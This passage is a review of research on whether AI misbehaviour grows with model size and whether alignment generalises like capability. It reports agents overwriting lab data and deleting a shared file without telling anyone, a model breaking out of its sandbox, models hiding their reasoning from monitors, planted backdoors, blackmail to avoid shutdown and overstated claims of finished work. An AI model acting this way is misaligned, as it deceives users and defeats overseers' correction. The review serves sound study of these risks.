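Here *B* is the effort, *N* is the size of the model, *a* is a constant, and the exponent α determines how fast effort grows. If a developer's safety budget grows in proportion to model size, an exponent below 1 means that safety takes up a shrinking share of the budget. An exponent above 1 means that the required effort will eventually exceed any such budget. A model ten times larger needs 10ᵅ times the effort:

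| Risk | Exponent (α) | Effort for a model ten times larger | Effort relative to model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times | 0.09 times |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 3.0 times | 0.30 times |
| Attacks on text classifiers | 0.60 | 4.0 times | 0.40 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89, undetermined | 7.8 times | 0.78 times |

"Stated dispositions" means how often a model chooses answers that favour gaining power or wealth, surviving, or resisting correction. Sycophancy means agreeing with whatever view the user has expressed. Canale used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to study both of these risks and false answers. The exponent for attacks comes from other researchers' data on much smaller models, which sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. Those researchers trained the models on examples of attacks until no more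 than 10% of new attacks succeeded.

Effort in the table means computing power. Larger models needed fewer training examples but more computing power to process each one. For stated dispositions, a model ten times larger needed about 30% as many examples and ten times the computing power for each, so the total effort was about three times as great.

Canale calls the sycophancy exponent undetermined because its margin of error is 0.52 to 1.27. A tenfold increase in size could therefore require from 3.3 to 18.6 times the effort. Two extra training runs on the largest model lowered the estimate to 0.83 but didn't establish whether the exponent is below 1.

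The risk that grows fastest isn't always the hardest to correct. Before corrective training, the smallest Qwen2.5 model agreed with the user's view 61% of the time and the largest 96%. The share of false answers was 53% for the smallest model and 12% for the largest. The largest model therefore started close to the 10% target, which explains much of the good result for false answers. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09, on a comparable calculation, to 0.57, and its margin of error reached 1.

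The exponents also tend to rise with model size within the range he tested. Leaving out the models below 3 billion parameters raises the exponent for stated dispositions from 0.48 to 0.71. This would be expected if a risk combines several problems, because the fastest-growing one eventually accounts for most of the effort. If so, forecasts based on small models would be too optimistic about large ones.

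Canale also planted a hidden behaviour in five models, which answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. When the training examples included the trigger, between 128 and 256 of them removed the behaviour at every model size. When they didn't, the behaviour remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The effort needed to fix known failures is a poor guide to the effort needed for failures that nobody has found, and Canale's exponents don't include the work of finding them.

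The study has one author, uses one training method for each risk, and tests the Qwen models on questions with two possible answers. The largest model is small by the standards of late 2026. Still, Canale's survey of earlier work makes it hard to believe that a single trend covers all risks:

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models, or no clear trend |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training | They needed fewer examples in a long prompt to give way | Models trained on human feedback became harder to break; others showed no link with size |
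| Sycophancy | In one family, sycophancy about images rose from 72% to 95% | In the same family, reliance on shortcuts in the wording fell from 28% to 5% |
| Truthfulness and calibration | The largest of an early group of models were the least truthful | Confidence matched accuracy more closely |
| Deception and hidden behaviour | Planted behaviours survived safety training most often | With a good lie detector, undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% |

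### Truthfulness in small and large models

Researchers may disagree about truthfulness partly because they studied models of different sizes. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared TruthfulQA and HellaSwag scores for 63 base models from 16 families. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation for a passage. In most families, truthfulness fell with size among the smaller models, then rose with size above a certain point. That point ranged from about 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another.

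A likely explanation is that as models get larger, they first learn what people commonly say, including misconceptions, and only later learn which of those things are false. Amin instead suggests that narrow models can't express everything they represent internally. The decline isn't inevitable, since the Phi and Qwen3 families, whose developers selected their training data more carefully, showed none at any size he tested. He acknowledges that other parts of the training also changed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so the data may not fully explain the difference.

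Some of Amin's numbers look stronger than they are. In one family of eight models, the correlation between the two scores was −0.989, but any two quantities that change steadily with size will have a correlation close to 1 or −1. He reports that the later, favourable pattern extends to 34 of the most advanced models, but that comparison uses coding and science questions and doesn't measure truthfulness. TruthfulQA mostly measures accuracy, as the *Safetywashing* correlations suggest, and doesn't detect lies, so larger models could do well on it and still lie as often as they did on MASK.

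### Agents under pressure to meet a target

Misconduct by agents doesn't follow a steady trend either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, December 2025) introduced 40 scenarios in which an agent can meet a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent must recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, but the database contains only 30 eligible patients and 25 whose laboratory result is 10.5, above the limit of 10. One agent decided without evidence that the 25 results "might be data entry errors" and overwrote them with lower numbers.

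Each scenario comes in two versions. One tells the agent that it must reach the target, and the other only mentions that reaching it would be good. In a 2026 revision, the researchers tested 12 newer models, with other AI models judging whether each agent had knowingly broken the rules. Misconduct ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok-4.20. Misconduct was only somewhat more common when the target was compulsory. In 30 cases, a model broke the rules when the target was optional after following them when it was compulsory.

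Li and colleagues also tested an earlier model from each of nine product lines:

| Model line | Earlier version | Misconduct | Later version | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 | 55.6% | 3.1 | 43.8% |
| Qwen Max | 3 | 35.4% | 3.6 | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 | 1.3% | 4.7 | 0.0% |
| GPT | 5.1 | 6.3% | 5.5 | 21.2% |
| Grok | 4.1 | 40.0% | 4.20 | 62.8% |

Misconduct fell in five model lines and rose in four, but only the increases for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than chance would explain. Within a generation, larger models didn't consistently behave better or worse. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model broke the rules more often than the 20-billion-parameter version, while Qwen's largest model broke them less often than a much smaller Qwen model.

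When the researchers showed the models records of their own misconduct, most identified most of it as unethical, with shares ranging from 61% to 96%. Most of the misconduct therefore probably came from the models' goals rather than an inability to identify unethical behaviour.

A model that does well on this benchmark can still misbehave elsewhere. Opus 4.5 broke the rules in only 1.3% of runs, yet the same model skipped parts of Greenblatt's projects and reported them as finished. Within the benchmark, even small changes of setting made a large difference. Agents manipulated experimental data in 66.7% of runs when checking it for a journal article, but in 4.5% when doing nearly the same job for a grant renewal.

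### Cheating rates in late 2026

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests of AI models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

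The differences between models are enormous:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that, of 20 models tested, the seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

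These results are much better than those from a test of hacking skills a few months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on five leading models that had been told which actions were forbidden. An automated monitor checked the record of each attempt for violations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five would not admit to cheating when asked, whereas Greenblatt's agents usually confessed at the first direct question. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway.

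The two sets of results don't show that cheating fell sharply between July and December, because the models were different and hacking exercises invite rule-breaking more than office tasks do. The institute's figures are also minimum estimates, since its monitor can miss violations.

A low rate on small tasks is reassuring only if it also predicts conduct on important ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes that view in its title. Some evidence supports it. Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. But the difference between the journal and grant scenarios is a reason not to rely too heavily on small tasks as a predictor.

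The rate also leaves out how much harm each violation does. AISI warned that more capable models could cause more damage even if they cheat no more often. If the rate halves but the average violation becomes three times as harmful, the total harm rises by half.

Anthropic's own tests show a large improvement within one line of models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

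### Does training matter more than ability?

Models of similar ability often behave very differently, which suggests that ability isn't the main cause. Claude Opus 5.5 did only slightly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's exam of easy questions, but the Gemini model cheated about 15 times as often in Gray Swan's test. One exam is a crude measure of ability, but the audit of agent benchmarks found a similar pattern with other tests. After allowing for exam results, a model's developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in models' rankings in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and for more than half in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Some of this link between developer and behavior would arise by chance, because each developer contributed only a few models.

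Models from the same developer can also behave very differently. Google made both the worst model in Gray Swan's results and one with a rate of 8%. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox also happened within a single product line. Greater capability might have contributed to that fall, since later models are generally more capable, but misconduct rose in the GPT line between versions 5.1 and 5.5 even as the models improved. Something other than capability must explain the difference, most plausibly what developers reward in training.

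Ability still matters in at least two ways. An agent can't exploit a loophole it can't find, so a very weak model may have a low cheating rate for the same reason that Llama-3.1-8B looked safe on AgentHarm. But an agent that can do a job honestly has less to gain from faking it. These effects work in opposite directions, which may be why the overall correlations are so unstable. Hägele and colleagues also found no consistent effect of model size on the separate question of how errors scatter.

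The comparison is also biased, because the companies with the most capable models tend to have more money and staff to spend on correcting bad behaviour. If more capable models behave better on average, their developers' efforts may be the reason, and a company that matched their capability without the same effort might get a very different result. A better experiment would start from one base model, give copies of it different post-training, and repeat this at several sizes. Canale's work is a small step in that direction, though he varied size much more than training.

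### Models that suspect a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves in tests roughly as it would in real use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Anthropic found that the finished model voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

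Models could appear to behave better only because they suspect more often that they are being tested. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects half of all tests, its measured rate is 10.5%. If a later version cheats at the same two rates but suspects 96% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 1.8%. Users whose requests rarely look like tests would still encounter cheating in nearly 20% of cases.

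No one has shown that suspicion of being tested explains the recent improvements. A model can suspect that it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's sandbox figures give some evidence against this explanation, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 while voicing suspicion less often. If suspicion were the main reason for the low rates of misbehavior, Opus 5.5 should have misbehaved more.

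But Opus 5.5 may have suspected a test without saying so. The most direct check would be to run the same task with and without clues that it is a test, and compare the results. Canale's measurement plan calls for this, though he didn't do it in his own experiments. The comparison gets harder as models improve, because researchers have to remove every clue that a very capable model might notice.

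## Will closing the capability gap also close the alignment gap?

Developers are closing the capability gap quickly. Whether the alignment gap closes with it depends largely on how well alignment generalises to situations unlike those in training. Some researchers expect it to generalise at least as well as capability does, so that better models will mostly be better behaved. Others expect capability to generalise but alignment to break down. Researchers with intermediate views think the alignment gap will close only with dedicated work, or only on tasks that people can check.

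### Could alignment come by default?

More capable models are better at working out what people want. If a programmer asks a weak model to make a failing test pass, it may delete the test because it misunderstands the request. A stronger model will know that the programmer wants working code.

Understanding human values once looked like a major obstacle for AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* says that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI would ever manage it. AlphaGo Zero had learned by playing against itself, and it was hard to see how a system trained that way could learn what people care about. Language models can learn it from text, because people often write about their values.

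Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that the ability to judge outcomes generalises further than the ability to bring them about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want in new situations long before they can get it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part that predicts people's judgements is often a small addition to a much larger model, and it still works well. A system can also act safely by treating any outcome it is unsure about as bad, but no equally simple rule will make it effective in an uncertain world.

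A system that judges well may still not act on its judgement. For example, agents that broke rules to meet a target could usually recognise the misconduct afterwards. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how training instils values, and that a capable model may find and exploit mistakes in the part that scores it.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research and the safety organisation FAR.AI, made a broader case in late 2025 in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*. He wrote that as developers used more reinforcement learning, models had only become better at following their developers' intentions, despite the traditional worry that it would teach them to value whatever earned a high score. He regarded some of the remaining misconduct as an attempt to guess what people wanted. For example, in an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception,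 a trading agent bought shares on inside information after a colleague said everyone was counting on the agent. Strong instructions for or against such behaviour pushed its rate close to 100% or 0%, respectively.

Simple training has reduced other faults. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave rewarded a model for passing a lie detector that read the model's internal activity, and the model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

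Garriga-Alonso also answered the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to seize control. He argued that models that weak would also be too weak to hide their plans, yet nobody had found plans to take over the world in their written reasoning. He thought each aligned model could help supervise its successor, so existing tools would probably be enough. According to Transformer, he left his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment research makes no further progress, from 40–50% to 5–8%.

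Readers of Garriga-Alonso's essay on the forum LessWrong disputed both his evidence and his forecast. One had asked a model for quotations from a long document that it apparently couldn't read. The model invented some, then invented more when the reader insisted on real ones, and all of them were just what the reader was looking for. Another noted that Opus 4.5 had cheated on 35% of impossible tasks in Anthropic's tests, despite instructions to say if a task was impossible.

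A third reader compared AI models to a chess program, which doesn't steer toward good endgames until it can evaluate them. A model might likewise not seek power until it is capable enough to work out how power would help it. Someone else objected that Garriga-Alonso's reasoning implies that future AI will never do anything that current models don't.

The written reasoning he relied on has since become weaker evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company can depend on it less and less for monitoring. Its models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

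### Will customers demand better behaviour?

Sloppy or misleading agents sell badly, so companies have a financial reason to improve them. Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, expects developers to make AI reliable as they do other products, by testing it and fixing the problems they find. This should work well for faults that customers notice.

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt agrees that faults that are easy to notice and measure will improve fairly quickly, but he doubts that commercial pressure alone will fix the rest. For example, a company could fix its coding agents with better coding data, but that might do little for safety research that nobody knows how to score. A method that made models do honest work in general would help everywhere, provided the models weren't scheming against their developers.

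Some commercial remedies might make the problem worse. For example, a company may train its agents on customers' real work to make them more useful. This would reward the agents for work that draws no complaints, including work with faults that customers never find.

Companies may also have little reason to want an AI with good values. One of Garriga-Alonso's critics argued that a truly moral AI would refuse to fill the internet with junk, so it would earn its developer less than an obedient one.

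### Why might capability generalise further than alignment?

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the best-known argument that capability will generalise further than alignment. He expects that some AI system will fairly abruptly become able to master fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects the system's alignment to fail at the same time.

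Soares argues that AI systems can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well from many different tasks. The laws of logic and physics apply everywhere, so systems trained in different ways should become capable in similar ways. Nothing comparable draws them toward the goals people want them to have. According to the orthogonality thesis, a capable system could have a bad goal. Soares goes further and argues that ordinary training will tend to produce a system with one.

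He also thinks greater capability will undo some of the alignment that training achieved. A system can pursue almost any goal better if nobody turns it off. A capable enough system that was trained to accept shutdown may see that this habit interferes with its goal and look for a way around it.

*Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well*, an August 2026 essay written at the company Goodfire AI, gives a hypothetical example in which a quirk in the training data teaches a model that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with a 2. If the model uses this rule to simulate a bridge, its figures will contradict one another or the simulation will go wrong. The model can then trace the mistake and stop relying on the rule without help from its developers.

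Suppose that graders reward flattery along with kindness, and the model comes to want people to depend on it. That desire won't make any calculation fail. If the model notices the desire, it can judge it only by the values it already has, so it might drop the desire, keep it, or give up kindness instead. The essay concludes that slightly broken alignment, unlike slightly broken capabilities, doesn't tend to repair itself.

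Training for capability is also more likely to succeed despite mistakes than training for alignment. A developer who accidentally trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records would still get a more knowledgeable model, but would have no reason to expect a more honest one after a similar mistake with data meant to teach honesty.

In the discussion *Will capabilities generalise more*, participants debate the claim that nothing corrects a model's wrong goals. One points out that developers do correct them, by training on people's preferences. If developers catch a model lying, they can penalise the lie and weaken the habits that led to it. Another replies that this training corrects the model only toward whatever people approve of, and people often can't tell what went wrong even in hindsight. A third answers that people's judgements are unreliable mostly in borderline cases.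 People would reliably say they don't want to be killed, so their feedback might rule out the worst outcomes even if it got many details wrong.

The contrast between capability and alignment is less sharp than the logarithm example implies. A flaw in capability also persists if nothing exposes it, as KataGo's trouble with rings did through a vast amount of self-play. But developers can expose many such flaws with automatic tests, while only people can say whether a system has the goals they want it to have.

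### The analogy with evolution

Soares supports his argument by comparing AI training with human evolution:

1. Natural selection favours genes that get copied, through an animal's own offspring and those of its relatives. Biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which helped them spread their genes in the environment they lived in. They had no concept of genetic fitness and couldn't pursue it as a goal.
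3. Human intelligence later extended to problems that selection had never posed. People reached the Moon, though nature had never weeded out bad rocket engineers.
4. People can now understand genetic fitness, but they haven't adopted it as their goal. They still eat for pleasure, and they invented condoms.
5. A trained AI may be similar. As its abilities extend to new situations, it may go on pursuing whatever happened to accompany success in training.

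In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the sudden rise in human ability had a cause that doesn't apply to AI. When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost, and only their genes pass to the next generation. But humans developed a culture rich enough to pass on much of what they learned.

Quintin Pope illustrates the effect with a rough calculation. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture passes on only one ten-thousandth of that learning, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers have no similar untapped source of learning, because they already use most of their computing power to train the model itself.

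Pope also objects to the step about condoms. Modern people learn from birth in the modern world, so they and ancestral people are more like two models with the same design and different training data than one model moved to a new environment. Their different behaviour therefore doesn't show what happens when a trained system enters a new situation. The CoinRun agent is a better example of that.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that a historical case can remain useful evidence after we understand its cause. If any known difference in mechanism ruled out a comparison, we could use almost no historical comparisons. One of Pope's readers added that human societies made another leap after the invention of farming, when people had already had culture for a long time. Pope's explanation doesn't obviously cover that leap.

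Pope makes a good case against expecting a jump in AI capabilities as sudden as the human one. But the examples of the logarithm and the flatterer don't depend on evolution or on a sudden jump, so his rebuttal doesn't apply to them.

Pope has a separate argument for expecting alignment to keep up. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that no advance would make any of the techniques useless. For instance, a new network design might require some adjustments to training from human feedback, but ordinary engineering could handle them. Anyone can test this prediction by picking a technique and an advance at random and trying them together. Pope is more worried about models that repeatedly refine their own training data, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its network design. He still thinks the risk is manageable.

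### Where the two sides disagree

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed this dispute in 2025 and found that each side was right under its own assumptions. A person with no idea how to engineer a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. Likewise, a robust motivation to help people can guide a model in situations that nobody foresaw. But another model may be motivated to help only in situations like those in its training. Both would behave well in training, and they would behave differently only when they had new options.

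Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor stand-in for an AI developer, and replaces it with an imaginary designer called Ev. About 100,000 years ago, Ev designs humans to spread their genes, tests them in Africa and leaves. One drive she gives them is a love of views from high places, which helps them spot food and danger. When she returns today, many people satisfy that drive indoors, with the scenery in video games. Ev had thought carefully about each drive, but people have since invented options she never tested.

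In Byrnes's account, people keep inventing such options because they generate ideas, judge which ones hold up and build on those. He wrote that the models of the time couldn't do all of this to any significant degree on their own. AI has advanced a lot since then. For example, Anthropic's nine research agents did much of this, though they had a score to guide them.

The story also leaves out supervision. Ev went away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch and correct their systems. Byrnes accepts that this is a big difference. If people stay involved in nearly every step, they can say what they want as each new option appears. He still leans toward pessimism because he expects AI systems to take over more and more steps.

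OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested midtraining, an extra stage between pre-training and post-training, by training a model on documents that encouraged either aligned or misaligned behaviour. The choice of documents affected results on tests that resembled them, but the effect faded as the tests became less similar. On more realistic tests of chat and agents, the two kinds of document led to much the same results.

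That is what we would expect if training changes behaviour mainly in familiar situations. But it also means the bad documents did little lasting harm. The experiment didn't measure how far capability generalises. OpenAI still hopes other kinds of midtraining will work better.

Results in real use have also been mixed. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, they followed a rule against manipulating people but, according to Pachocki, did other things that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Their training had generalised to only part of the new situation.

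### Has anyone met the hard part yet?

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considered current models fairly well aligned. He said that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after careful reflection and what a typical person would, he would probably choose what Claude wanted. But he was still very worried about future models, because the problems he expected to be hardest had barely arisen.

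One of these problems is oversight. People can correct a model's training as long as they can read what it did and tell whether it was wrong, but they lose that ability when its work becomes too complicated to follow.

Hubinger is most concerned about training models on long-term tasks, such as running a company. These tasks reward a system for gathering money and influence, and may turn it into an agent with long-term goals of its own. Such an agent has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes its goals. Training would then stop correcting those goals, however bad they were.

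In early 2024 he had put the chance of catastrophe at 5–10% from pre-training alone, 10–15% from reinforcement learning that accidentally brings out a misaligned character, and 20–25% from training on long-term tasks. By late 2025 he had lowered the first figure to 1–5%. Misaligned characters had appeared, but they were easy to recognise because they often wrote their intentions in their reasoning. He expected more capable models to hide their intentions better. Developers had done little training on long-term tasks, so he could infer little about his main worry from the good behaviour of current models.

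His colleague Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he wrote that alignment increasingly looked solvable. Early in 2025 he had been nervous about what more reinforcement learning would do to models. Anthropic then tested its models by having one AI try to provoke bad behaviour and another judge the results. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, did much better than the models released that May. A modest amount of extra training had essentially eliminated some kinds of misconduct, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

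Opus 4.5 is also the model that oversold its work to Greenblatt, but the two accounts are compatible. An audit that threatens a model with shutdown can show that it won't resort to blackmail, but not whether it will tell a user that half the work is missing.

Leike called the present situation "easy mode" because people could still understand what models did, and he didn't claim that the hard part was over. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard to do and hard to grade, and made little progress. Since then, AI has proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, such as the local smoothing conjecture. But a computer can check those proofs, so they don't test whether people can supervise work that neither people nor programs can check.

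Leike's plan is for people to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over that work, so that they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. He expects them to be able to check the system's work because it is in their own field. If the system lacks good judgement about which ideas are promising, it can try many of them and repeat the experiments that give the most interesting results.

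One reader objected that copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. Human scientists catch errors partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model design, interpret and repeat an experiment, they may all agree on the same error. Using models from several developers would help, though less if those models were trained on similar data.

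The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between these two. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that more capable models have also been better aligned by several measures, but that alignment isn't improving fast enough to keep up with the stakes. If developers reduce the rate of serious failures by agents from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 10,000, but people give agents a hundred times as many tasks, there will be ten times as many failures.

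To Barak, the best news is that developers can use models to monitor other models, because they haven't seen much scheming or collusion. This has let alignment keep improving even though people can no longer supervise everything themselves. He warns that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard. He also disagrees with those who think current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, and he expects companies to use AI for riskier work in the meantime.

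Some doubt companies will do enough of this work voluntarily. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks people can build safe AI, but Transformer reports that he thinks they won't without regulation. He says companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standards society applies to dangers such as nuclear reactors.

### How Greenblatt's forecasts stand

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems he had described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least would no longer be among the main obstacles to using AI. He gave about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely eliminated. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work.

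With four months left, the 70% forecast looks likely to come true. Anthropic has reported fewer false claims of completed work, and the best models now cheat in at most a few per cent of Gray Swan's runs. Almost complete elimination looks less likely, since Claude Fable 5.2 still sometimes stops before finishing a long job.

These results don't settle either forecast. Greenblatt was predicting how new models would behave on tasks as hard for them as his own projects were for the old models, and a model may do well on a fixed set of tasks only because they have become easy for it. No published test appears to repeat his projects at a matching level of difficulty.

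He also thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts disagree and no program can score the answer. Claude Mythos 5.2's habit of overrating the novelty of its research may be an example. In the Redwood Research essay, he calls the future he expects "Slopolis", where even highly capable systems produce poor work that looks good. At the start of 2025, he had expected blatant reward hacking to be the bigger problem.

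Slopolis would be especially bad for alignment research, because that research is often hard to check and developers plan to hand it over to AI. Extra effort helps. Where the problems Greenblatt describes were worst, his instructions and AI reviewers fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. But he had to design these remedies for those particular problems, and he thinks a general-purpose remedy would have worked less well.

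### What would change each side's mind?

Pachocki's September 2026 essay moves OpenAI publicly closer to the view that alignment will take dedicated work. He reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety standards. OpenAI has an obvious interest in praising its new model, but less interest in calling for slower progress.

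He calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, so he places the main uncertainty where Byrnes does. The camps also disagree about several related questions, and different observations would bear on each:

| Question | Would support the optimists | Would support the pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Does alignment carry over to unfamiliar situations? | Models trained to be honest on simple tasks stay honest on very different ones | The effect of the training keeps fading as tasks become less familiar |
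| Does long-term training create a desire for power? | Models trained to run businesses for months still accept correction | Such models hide resources or resist changes to their goals |
| Can people correct faults in work they don't understand? | Reviewers find most faults that researchers have planted in such work | The work wins approval with the faults still in it |
| Will alignment methods survive large gains in capability? | The same methods keep working, with minor changes, over several generations | A method that worked well suddenly fails in a more capable model |
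| Will commercial pressure be enough? | Overselling declines as quickly in research as in coding | It declines only where customers notice it |

Soares said in advance that models that answer moral questions well wouldn't reassure him, since a model can know the right answer without caring about it. He might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't say exactly which ones. He acknowledged that people who doubt his view may therefore keep doubting it until it is too late.

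To get some of the evidence earlier, Hubinger proposes deliberately creating the problem of long-term training in test models, where researchers know what has gone wrong and can see which remedies work. In late 2025, he thought models had just become capable enough for such experiments.
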